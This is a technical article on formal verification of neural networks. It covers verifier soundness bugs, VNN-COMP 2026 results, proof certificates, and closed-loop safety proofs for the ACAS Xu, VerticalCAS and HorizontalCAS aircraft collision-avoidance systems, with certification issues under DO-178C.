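One response is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces a benchmark of 912 such problems in plain C and uses it to evaluate eight general software verifiers. The benchmark's largest networks have 170,000 parameters, so an ACAS Xu network would be well within its size range.

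A user can also account for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. Suppose an error analysis shows that rounding changes each ACAS Xu score by at most 0.001. A proof that the clear-of-conflict score always exceeds the lowest score by more than 0.002 then also shows that clear-of-conflict never has the lowest score in the rounded network.

### Bugs in verifiers

Some image networks contain average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across the image and output the average of the values inside it. The library auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated the window as if it always moved by its own width. When the window moved by less, so that neighbouring windows overlapped, the library computed wrong bounds without warning, and both verifiers "proved" properties that were false.

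Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) found this bug by testing verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases.

The same tests revealed false proofs by the version of Marabou that competed in 2023. It had reported proofs for every instance of a VNN-COMP benchmark of vision transformers, which are image networks more complicated than plain ReLU networks. The organisers later found those results unsound. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it worked with Gurobi, the external solver, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is still unknown.

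### Replaying counterexamples

To check a counterexample, the user only has to run the network on it. For an aircraft, the user should run the compiled code on the processor that the aircraft will use, since other hardware may round differently.

If a counterexample fails the replay, the property may still be false. The output is probably very close to the limit, and the query is best treated as unresolved. Replaying Reluplex's counterexamples could also explain why it refuted φ2 on one more network than the 2026 competition tools did. If one of those counterexamples fails, rounding is the likely explanation.

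Before VNN-COMP changed its rules for counterexamples in 2026, it allowed them to violate the constraints slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance can turn a true property into a false one. For example, the ramp function satisfies f(x) ≤ 0 for every x from −2 to 0. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit x = 0.0001, where f(x) is above 0. The organisers would have had to accept both this counterexample and a correct proof of the property.

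Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore any output values that the tool supplied. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the output also satisfies the description of a violation exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" receives a penalty.
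- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool receives full points, but tools that answered "holds" receive no penalty.

On the ACAS Xu networks, a difference of 0.0001 corresponds to only about 0.04 on the original scale, where φ1 has a limit of 1,500. But it can still change the advice when two advisories have nearly equal scores.

The results appear to contain at least one such case. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. If 17 properties fail, at most 33 can hold, so the organisers must have accepted contradictory answers to at least one instance. The 0.0001 tolerance is the likely reason.

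Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds numbers, so a result very close to the limit could change on another machine. The fixed software makes the verdict repeatable but does not establish what the network would do in exact arithmetic.

### Comparing tools

A "holds" result is more convincing if another verifier reaches it independently. For ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and nnenum proved the same 139 benchmark instances by different methods, so one programming error is unlikely to have affected all three verifiers.

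Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code. The pooling bug affected both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, so a user who compared only those two could have seen matching false proofs. Both use auto_LiRPA, as does SuperSimple. Several other verifiers depend on the Gurobi solver, so they could share its errors.

On the hardest instances, only one tool may finish, leaving no other answer to compare. Marabou's unsound results in 2023 were on such instances, and a similar pattern appeared in 2026. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, was credited with proving all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. But on a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

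ACT's 200 proofs may be correct, and nobody had submitted a valid counterexample to any of them. But the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. A user should look for independent evidence before relying on these proofs.

SobolBox is a clearer example of the same weakness. It bases its "holds" answers on sampling, so they are not sound. The organisers credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. On an image-generation benchmark, they credited it with nine proofs, one more than α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each received. An unsound "holds" answer counts as correct if the property is true, or if it is false and nobody finds a counterexample.

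### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier can keep its own rounding errors from making its bounds wrong by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For g on the interval from 0 to 1.2, the sum x + 16,777,216 then lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so g lies between 0 and 2. This range contains both the exact values, 0 to 1.2, and the two values that the running network outputs, so the verifier can no longer report that g ≤ 1.5.

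These bounds hold for the deployed network only if the verifier accounts for every operation in the order the network performs it. If the deployed code adds numbers in a different order, the user needs an additional margin.

PyRAT's developers claim that its bounds remain valid under rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs, which the tool can use for larger networks. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but on one with a GPU in 2026, so its rounding guarantee may not apply to all its 2026 results. A user who needs the guarantee can run PyRAT on a CPU and accept longer running times.

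### Proof certificates

Instead of trusting the verifier, a user can have it produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check. The certificates use the Farkas lemma. By this theorem, if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1.

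For the ramp function, a certificate for f ≤ 1.2 can start from the negated property, y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1.2, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two units, and split on the first unit:

- If the first unit is off, then y₁ = 0, so −y₂ ≥ 1.2. Adding y₂ ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 1.2.
- If the first unit is on, then y₁ = x, so x − y₂ ≥ 1.2. The second unit always satisfies y₂ − x ≥ −1, and adding this gives 0 ≥ 0.2.

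The certificate records the split and the multipliers, which are all 1 here, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. It confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, performs the additions and checks that they give a contradiction.

The checker can use exact fractions even if the verifier rounded its numbers. Suppose the verifier multiplied y₂ − x ≥ −1 by 0.9999 instead of 1. The sum in the second case would be 0.0001x − 0.0001y₂ ≥ 0.2001. Since x is at most 2 and y₂ is at least 0, the left side is at most 0.0002, so the contradiction remains. A larger error might invalidate the certificate, but the checker would then reject it rather than accept a false property.

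Marabou can produce such certificates. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this feature and reported little overhead in tests on ACAS Xu. The work of checking a certificate depends on the number of cases, since each needs its own contradiction. A certificate for a search as long as Reluplex's on φ6 would therefore be very large.

The checker may contain bugs too, but it is small enough to verify formally. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, to build a separate checker for Marabou's proofs. They say their checker gives stronger independent guarantees than Marabou's own checking.

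A certificate proves only that the listed constraints have no solution. If a verifier misreads a pooling layer and passes the wrong constraints to the checker, the checker can accept a valid proof about a different network. The checker should therefore build the constraints from the original network file, or someone should separately verify the verifier's translation of that file into constraints. An exact certificate also does not rule out that rounding in the deployed code could break the property.

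Certificates are still uncommon. Zhou and colleagues point out that each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier. VNN-COMP does not require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for "holds" answers.

### Testing with planted counterexamples

Testing a verifier on true properties cannot reveal false proofs, and testing it on false properties with obvious counterexamples is not much better. Many verifiers first run a quick attack to search for a counterexample, and if it finds one, they return "violated" without running the code that produces proofs.

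Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to contain counterexamples that such attacks miss. They chose a random input, a permitted change to it and a wrong label, then trained the network to give that label at the altered input and correct labels nearby. They kept the wrong label's margin over the others small, because a large margin made the counterexample easier to find. In two of the networks, the average distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled input was less than 0.001 in every coordinate.

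The researchers kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, 206 in total across 26 networks. One of these attacks took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. The researchers also included instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

They tested seven configurations of four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The following configurations gave false proofs:

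| Verifier | Network type | False proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh, a smooth activation function | 10 of 18 |

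PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supported vision transformers. No configuration gave a false proof on the 137 planted instances whose networks had only fully connected or convolutional layers and ReLUs. This is encouraging for ACAS Xu, whose networks are fully connected. But a verifier also passes the test if it runs out of time. This happened often and may partly explain the lack of false proofs.

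Problems with known answers can also come from logic. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created a VNN-COMP benchmark by turning 100 random 3-SAT problems, half of them solvable, into ReLU networks. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly.

Another test works without known answers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares every unit's value with the bounds it has computed. A value outside its bounds shows that the bounds are wrong, even if the verifier's final answer is right.

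### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

A wrong answer costs 150 points, as much as 15 correct answers earn. Ladner and colleagues record 1,135 wrong answers in the regular track:

| Tool | Accepted answers | Wrong answers | Main benchmarks with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | – |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | text classification, SoundnessBench |
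| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | – |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 3-SAT puzzles |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | distribution shift, ACAS Xu |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 3-SAT puzzles |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | text classification |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | image generation |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | most benchmarks |

The organisers' count of 1,135 errors includes both false "holds" answers and missing or invalid counterexamples, some of which came from Agate's output bug. False proofs are much more serious for a safety argument because they can hide a dangerous fault, while an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time.

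Penalties for wrong answers affected the ranking. Without its 94 wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth. α,β-CROWN lost first place on the competition's version of SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had proposed, because of one wrong answer. It had 59 correct answers out of 60, while vibecheck had 53 and no errors.

### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

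Vibecheck came second in both tracks of the competition. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI tool wrote the code from their instructions. They used Claude Code for two months, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. They had considerable expertise, since they also develop nnenum and Bak helped organise the competition.

Vibecheck's record is good evidence that it works well on the competition's benchmarks. It gave no wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN proved at least as many instances on every benchmark in the regular track, so α,β-CROWN probably also proved most of the 1,947 instances that vibecheck proved. Other tools certainly agree with vibecheck on the ACAS Xu benchmark.

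The record is weaker evidence of how vibecheck would behave on a new network. A "holds" answer can be shown to be wrong only if the property is false, and vibecheck found counterexamples to 1,161 of the false properties. On at least 22 others, α,β-CROWN found an accepted counterexample and vibecheck did not. Vibecheck gave no false proofs on those 22, but it may have run out of time. A tool that gave a false proof in one of every eight such cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 22.

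Most of the benchmarks were also public before the competition, many of them for years, so developers could compare their tools' answers with published results and fix any discrepancies. This removes the errors that those benchmarks expose, but a bug like the one in the pooling layers can go unnoticed until someone tries a network with an unusual setting.

People wrote the code behind the pooling bug, so the use of AI does not by itself make vibecheck less trustworthy than its competitors. But a program may be harder to review if its developers did not write most of it. Proof certificates would reduce this problem, because the checker examines each proof without relying on the code that found it.

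## From one network to a whole encounter between aircraft

ACAS X is meant to prevent near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. None of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked rules one out. Each property concerns the advisory at a single moment, but an encounter can last more than a minute, with a new advisory every second or two.

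Advisories that are each sensible on their own can still lead to a collision. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship, and a vertical collision-avoidance system advises a descent. The pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb and reacts a few seconds late, by which time the ownship is above the intruder. Climbing is now the better choice, so the system reverses its advice just as the pilot begins to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, traced possible near collisions to repeated reversals of this kind.

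ACAS Xu also switches networks during an encounter, since the choice of network depends on the last advisory. For example, if N₃,₃ advises strong right, the next decision comes from N₅,₃. A proof about N₃,₃ does not cover what N₅,₃ advises next. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, which includes all the networks, the response to each advisory and the motion of both aircraft.

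### Moving cells through an encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer divide the possible situations into cells, small boxes that each cover a range of positions, headings or climb rates. Their procedure works as follows:

1. For every cell and every network, a verifier determines which advisories the network can give somewhere in the cell.
2. The program marks all cells in which an encounter can begin, such as those with the intruder at the edge of sensor range.
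3. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, it uses the equations of motion to bound where the aircraft could be one second later. It then marks every cell that overlaps this region.
4. It repeats step 3 for the newly marked cells. If a near-collision cell becomes marked, the proof fails. If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no near collision, the aircraft stay apart indefinitely, because further steps only produce the same cells.

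The situation includes the last advisory, so the program can always determine which network to use next. The set of marked cells is not guaranteed to stop changing, but it did stop in every experiment that reached no near collision.

If the aircraft move as the equations assume, the marked cells include every situation that can occur, so the method is sound. The cells also include some situations that cannot occur, so a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe. This overestimate can grow with every step.

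A small example shows how. Let the state be a single number x, let the controller be the ramp function f, and let the next state be x − f(x). From any start between 0 and 2, the system reaches 0 within two steps. Now suppose a method bounds x and f(x) separately. It subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from a number between 0 and 2, which gives a range of −1 to 2. The next step starts from this wider range and widens it further. Dividing the range into cells limits the damage:

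| Step | True states | No cells | Cells of width 1 | Cells of width ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −½ to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −½ to ½ |
| 3 | 0 | −3 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −½ to ½ |

If every state below −¾ were unsafe, the proof would fail with cells of width 1 and succeed with cells of width ½. But using smaller cells means checking many more of them, as with input splitting.

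When an aircraft turns, a box of possible positions becomes a curved region, and enclosing that region in a new box adds further error. Boxes in terms of distance and angle were especially loose, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained their horizontal networks on x and y coordinates instead. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) warns that rounding errors can also accumulate and lead to unsafe decisions.

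### Proofs for vertical and horizontal advisories

Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems inspired by early versions. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns.

VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Together they take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and they give the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time. In this system, τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The verifier ReluVal needed 5.5 processor-hours to find the possible advisories in all 653,600 cells used in the analysis.

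The proof assumed that the intruder flies level and that the ownship responds to an ordinary climb or descent advisory with an acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared, plus or minus δ. The researchers then raised δ until the proof failed:

| δ (ft/s²) | Guaranteed vertical separation when τ reaches 0 | After the marked cells settle | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
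| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | no |

At δ = 5, the guaranteed separation is only one foot above the limit, but the allowed accelerations run from 7.2 to 17.2, which covers the full range of 8.3 to 16.2 assumed in the table's design for these advisories. The proof is narrower than the design in other respects. When the advisory is clear-of-conflict, the proof limits the ownship's acceleration to 8, while the design allows 10.7. The design also allows the intruder to accelerate.

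Delay was harder to handle. To model a delay of up to three seconds, the researchers let the pilot follow any of the recent advisories. Near collisions became reachable even with δ = 0, because the network kept reversing its advice. Adding a rule outside the network to block a second reversal restored the proof.

HorizontalCAS has 40 networks. The researchers fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 processor-hours. With exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, it proved a separation of 1,046 feet. Four changes tested the limits of this result:

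- **Less exact turns.** Relaxing the turn rates slightly made the proof fail. The researchers retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks alert more often, and the proof then held with turn rates that vary by up to 0.2 degrees per second.
- **Equal speeds.** The proof failed. The method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship and catch it.
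- **Sensor error.** With position errors of up to 5 percent of the distance, ReluVal took about 100 times longer and the proof failed. In many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the advice might alternate until the aircraft met.
- **Late detection.** The researchers also let intruders appear closer to the ownship. The proof succeeded when an intruder directly ahead was at least 11,600 feet away at the start, but not when it could be as close as 10,000 feet.

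### Comparing the networks with their table

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the same procedure to networks they had trained on an early prototype table for ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft.

The first check covered single decisions. Neighbouring table entries with the same advisory were grouped into boxes, and Marabou tested whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box. In a sample of about 1 percent of the boxes, the networks agreed with the table on an average of 97.7 percent of the volume. Every network had some counterexamples, and the worst network agreed with the table on only 67 percent of the volume.

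The closed-loop proof succeeded anyway. A wrong advisory in a small region need not cause a collision, because the aircraft soon leave that region and the next advisory can correct the error. So checking properties of single decisions is not enough to establish that a system is safe or that it is unsafe.

The first attempt at the closed-loop proof, with 6.9 million cells, was inconclusive. With 34.6 million cells, it guaranteed a separation of 1,000 feet. The ownship flew at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. Irfan and colleagues then ran the same analysis on the original table, and repeated both analyses with turn rates that could vary by up to δ:

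| Intruder's starting position | δ (degrees per second) | Separation guaranteed for the table | Separation guaranteed for the networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| far away, horizontally or vertically | 0 | 781 ft | 1,000 ft |
| far away, horizontally or vertically | 0.1 | 410 ft | 819 ft |
| far away, horizontally or vertically | 0.2 | 280 ft | 475 ft |
| far away, at the same altitude | 0 | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
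| far away, at the same altitude | 0.3 | 541 ft | 993 ft |
| far away, at the same altitude | 0.5 | 460 ft | 820 ft |

In these tests, the networks passed the 500-foot limit whenever the table did, which is good evidence that the compression added no danger under these conditions. It does not show that the networks are safer than the table, because the figures are guaranteed minimums and the real separations may be larger. For the same reason, the table's figure of 410 feet does not prove that it allows a near collision.

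A strong turn means 3 degrees per second, but both this study and the HorizontalCAS study model it as 3.5 plus or minus δ, a range that includes 3 only if δ is at least 0.5. Irfan and colleagues reached this value for intruders at the same altitude, but not for the wider set of starting positions.

### Ten encounters with the original networks

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed the five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks from the 2017 study that are for aircraft at the same altitude. They defined ten closed-loop properties. Each describes one encounter, such as a head-on approach, a crossing from one side or an overtaking intruder, and requires the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart.

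Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship receives an advisory every two seconds. The ownship's starting position can vary by 5,000 feet to either side and by 200 feet forwards or backwards. NNV and nnenum each verified all ten properties. NNV took about 39 hours per property on average, and nnenum took 172 seconds.

Both tools track star sets of possible positions instead of fixed cells. If a set contains positions with different advisories, the tool has to follow each advisory separately. With two possible advisories at every step, the number of sets doubles each time and reaches 512 at the tenth step. The tool must also record which advisory belongs to which set. Otherwise it would have to combine every set with every advisory, which according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues would produce 781,250 sets at the same step.

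When the intruder approached from directly behind, NNV kept splitting sets until this growth exhausted its memory, according to *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, an earlier version of the study. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues therefore let the ownship's position vary only sideways in that encounter.

The same encounter is also sensitive to small differences between the two tools. In 1,000 simulations with random starts, the ownship's sideways position differed between the tools by an average of 243 feet and a maximum of more than 1,000 feet. When the intruder is almost exactly behind the ownship, a tiny numerical difference can decide whether the ownship turns left or right. Both tools found the encounter safe, but they verified slightly different behaviour.

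Ten encounters are a small part of the situations in which the networks may be used. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) note that closed-loop studies commonly assume fixed speeds, and propose a series of ACAS Xu benchmarks that starts with small uncertainties and builds up to the full problem.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran reached the opposite verdict on the ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). Their method starts from near collisions and works backwards to the situations that could have led to them. A backward path is possible only if the networks would give the required advisory at every step. The system is safe if every path ends before reaching a situation in which an encounter can begin.

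The method also quantises the state, rounding it to a point on a grid before it enters the network. All situations that round to the same point receive the same advisory, so the network only needs to run once per point. Bak (2024), in *CAREER*, describes this approach as combining reachability analysis with running networks in batches, intended for controllers with few inputs. Rounding changes the system slightly, so a dangerous path counts as a failure of the original networks only if it also occurs without rounding.

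Here is part of a trajectory from the 2022 paper. Angles are in degrees, and a direction of 180 means directly behind the ownship:

| Second | τ | Network | Advisory | Distance | Direction of intruder | Intruder's relative heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 16 | N₃,₅ | weak right | 4,208 ft | 177 | −10.4 |
| 64 | 12 | N₃,₄ | weak right | 3,367 ft | −166 | −4.4 |
| 68 | 8 | N₃,₄ | weak right | 2,532 ft | −152 | 1.6 |
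| 69 | 7 | N₃,₃ | strong right | 2,306 ft | −148 | 3.1 |
| 70 | 6 | N₅,₃ | strong right | 2,061 ft | −144 | 6.1 |
| 71 | 5 | N₅,₃ | strong right | 1,787 ft | −141 | 9.1 |

The relative heading changes by exactly 1.5 degrees per second after a weak advisory and 3 degrees per second after a strong one, with no delay. This means the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight. These conditions are favourable for a collision-avoidance system, and neither a slow pilot nor an erratic intruder can explain the failure.

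The changes in position correspond to speeds of about 1,200 feet per second for the intruder and 966 for the ownship. The intruder is overtaking from behind and would pass on the right. If the ownship flew straight from second 60, the aircraft would stay at least 2,800 feet apart. But the networks keep advising right turns, which take the ownship into the intruder's path. If the strong right turn continued after second 71, the aircraft would come within about 500 feet of each other four to five seconds later, just as their vertical separation reached zero.

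No single advisory in the table looks absurd, and each of the four networks involved contributes only part of the turn. Checking one decision at a time could easily miss this fault.

The result is consistent with the ten proofs by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. In their overtaking encounter, the intruder flies at 900 feet per second and the ownship at 463, with no vertical separation from the start, so the encounter uses different networks and speeds. Like φ1, the counterexample involves a speed far above that of ordinary drones but within the networks' design range.

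The networks could have learned this behaviour from the original table, or the compression could have introduced it. Replaying the encounter with the table's advisories would show which. The comparison by Irfan and colleagues cannot settle the question because it involves a different table, different networks and much lower speeds.

### Lattice controllers in linear systems

Closed-loop analysis is easier to bound in advance if the controller is a lattice network and the system it steers is linear. The next state is then Ax + Bμ(x), where x is the current state, μ(x) is the controller's output, and A and B are fixed matrices.

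Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, use the regions in which the lattice network follows a single formula. Within one region, μ(x) is linear, so the next state is a linear function of the current state, and the region maps to another polytope. The exact set of possible next states is the union of these polytopes. For the system x − f(x) above, the states from 0 to 1 move to 0, and those from 1 to 2 move to the interval from 0 to 1.

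For a fixed number of state variables n, this takes polynomial time in the size of the lattice network, but the exponent rises very quickly with n. The algorithm must describe each new polytope by inequalities, and the bound for this step contains the number of formulas raised to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹. That exponent is 8 for two state variables and 64 for five. Finding only the smallest box around all the next states avoids this step, because each region then needs just 2n linear programs.

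The guarantee covers one step at a time. After an exact step, the program must process every polytope in the union separately, so their number can multiply. Replacing the union with a box keeps the next step simple but adds states the system cannot reach. As Ferlez and Shoukry point out, this error depends on the system's motion and the accuracy of the boxes, not on the controller, so dividing the starting region into smaller parts can reduce the error.

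The tool L-TLLBox uses Fast BATLLNN to bound the controller's output over a box of states. If the bounds are close together, the tool calculates the next states directly. Otherwise, it halves the box along every side and repeats the check on each part.

The test of L-TLLBox against NNV used 40 lattice networks from the VNN-COMP benchmark, each controlling a random linear system with two state variables for three steps. L-TLLBox finished all 40, while NNV finished 11 within the limit of four days per problem. On those 11, L-TLLBox was 32 to 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's. The speedup is large, but the test gives little evidence about longer runs, and NNV had to read the lattice networks in an ordinary fully connected format.

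A one-step calculation can also prove safety for all time. A set of states is invariant if every state in it leads to another state in the same set. We can check whether a box is invariant by computing the smallest box around its next states and testing whether the original box contains it. For example, the interval from 0 to 2 is invariant when the next state is x − f(x), because all its next states lie between 0 and 1. If an invariant box contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, the system can never become unsafe.

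With a single control output, Fast BATLLNN can do this check without listing the regions where pairs of formulas cross. Each coordinate of the next state is a linear term plus a multiple of μ(x). If the coefficient of μ(x) is positive, multiplying every local linear function by it and adding the linear term gives another lattice function with the same groups. If it is negative, the same method works on the negative of the coordinate. The invariance check then becomes an upper and a lower limit on each coordinate.

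Neither ACAS Xu nor VerticalCAS fits this framework directly. ACAS Xu involves turning aircraft, which do not follow linear equations. VerticalCAS does have linear motion under a given acceleration, but its networks output scores for advisories, and the acceleration jumps when a different advisory scores best. The lattice results apply to controllers that output a continuous command, such as an acceleration.

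### Neural controllers at ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems over time, and one of its categories is for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results, from four tools and 12 benchmarks. Three of the tools had the following results on some of the harder problems:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
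| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | not settled |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not settled | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not settled |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | not settled | no result | not settled |

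The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously rather than at fixed intervals, so it solves a slightly different problem. On a single-pendulum benchmark, it found a violation of the property that the other three tools proved.

The navigation results suggest that training affects verification time as much as the choice of tool does. Both controllers are the same size, but the designers trained one on sets of uncertain states instead of single points, and CORA verified that one about 180 times faster.

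The main obstacle is still that the estimated set of possible states grows too large. For spacecraft docking, simulations looked stable, but CORA's estimate grew until it was useless. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after shrinking the starting region to a hundredth of its width in each varying coordinate. In a benchmark that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA proved that property for a smaller starting region, and no other tool proved it at all.

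VerticalCAS is the only collision-avoidance benchmark in the set. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending, and the ownship must stay at least 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. The full property allows the pilot several accelerations at each step, but the tools checked two simplified pilots. One always chooses the middle acceleration, and the other always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on every case:

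| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 ft/s | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 ft/s | refuted | refuted |

No advisory could satisfy the requirement from every start in the last two rows, so the refutations there are not evidence against the networks. Even with the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity, the ownship needs almost 30 feet to stop a descent of 25.5 feet per second and about 37 feet to stop one of 28.5, but the nearest intruder leaves it only 29 feet. The violations also occur at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so they are not near midair collisions. The row for 22.5 feet per second is more informative because its result depends on how the pilot responds.

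Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools settled essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach got considerably faster on several of them. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. None of the 12 benchmarks uses the 45 ACAS Xu networks, so the competition does not yet test whether a tool can handle the full problem that Sheikhi and Bak proposed.

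## What a proof contributes to approving aircraft and road vehicles

A proof helps get a network approved for use on an aircraft only if an aviation authority accepts it as evidence. Authorities have long-standing rules for software that people write, but these rules fit trained weights poorly. As of October 2026, the standard meant to address this was still a draft.

### Why the existing rules fit badly

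The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Its demands depend on how serious a failure would be, with assurance levels from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Developers write system requirements, refine them into software requirements and then write the code. They must trace every part of the code to a requirement and test every requirement.

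They also measure how much of the code these tests run. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and levels B and A add stricter rules about branches and conditions. If the tests never reach a statement, a test or a requirement is missing, or the statement shouldn't be there. Coverage therefore helps find functions that aren't in the requirements.

Traceability and test coverage both lose their value as checks for neural networks, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In an ACAS Xu network, property φ3 depends on all 13,000 or so parameters together, so it can't be traced to particular weights. Coverage becomes too easy to achieve, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree and a single test can reach 100 percent.

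The ramp function shows the problem with coverage. A program could compute its two units in a loop with one branch, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 0.5 the first unit is on and the second is off, so one test runs every statement and both branches. But that test covers only one of the three linear pieces, so it could miss a wrong weight that spoils the output for x between 1 and 2.

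### What a proof can add

A proof can provide evidence that the network does nothing unintended between the tested inputs, which coverage no longer provides, but only for a stated input region and a stated kind of misbehaviour. For example, a proof of φ3 rules out one bad advisory in a small box of inputs and does not rule out any other fault.

To exclude unintended behaviour more broadly, developers need a requirement that limits the output at every input. They can get one if the network is a surrogate, meaning a fast imitation of a slower or larger model, as the ACAS Xu networks are of their table. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a suitable check. Take a reference input X, and let each output f_i have a lower limit l_i(X) and an upper limit u_i(X). Let Ω be the box of inputs within 5 percent of X. The network passes if

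max over Z in Ω of g(Z; X) ≤ 0,

where g(Z; X) = max over i of max(f_i(Z) − u_i(X), l_i(X) − f_i(Z)).

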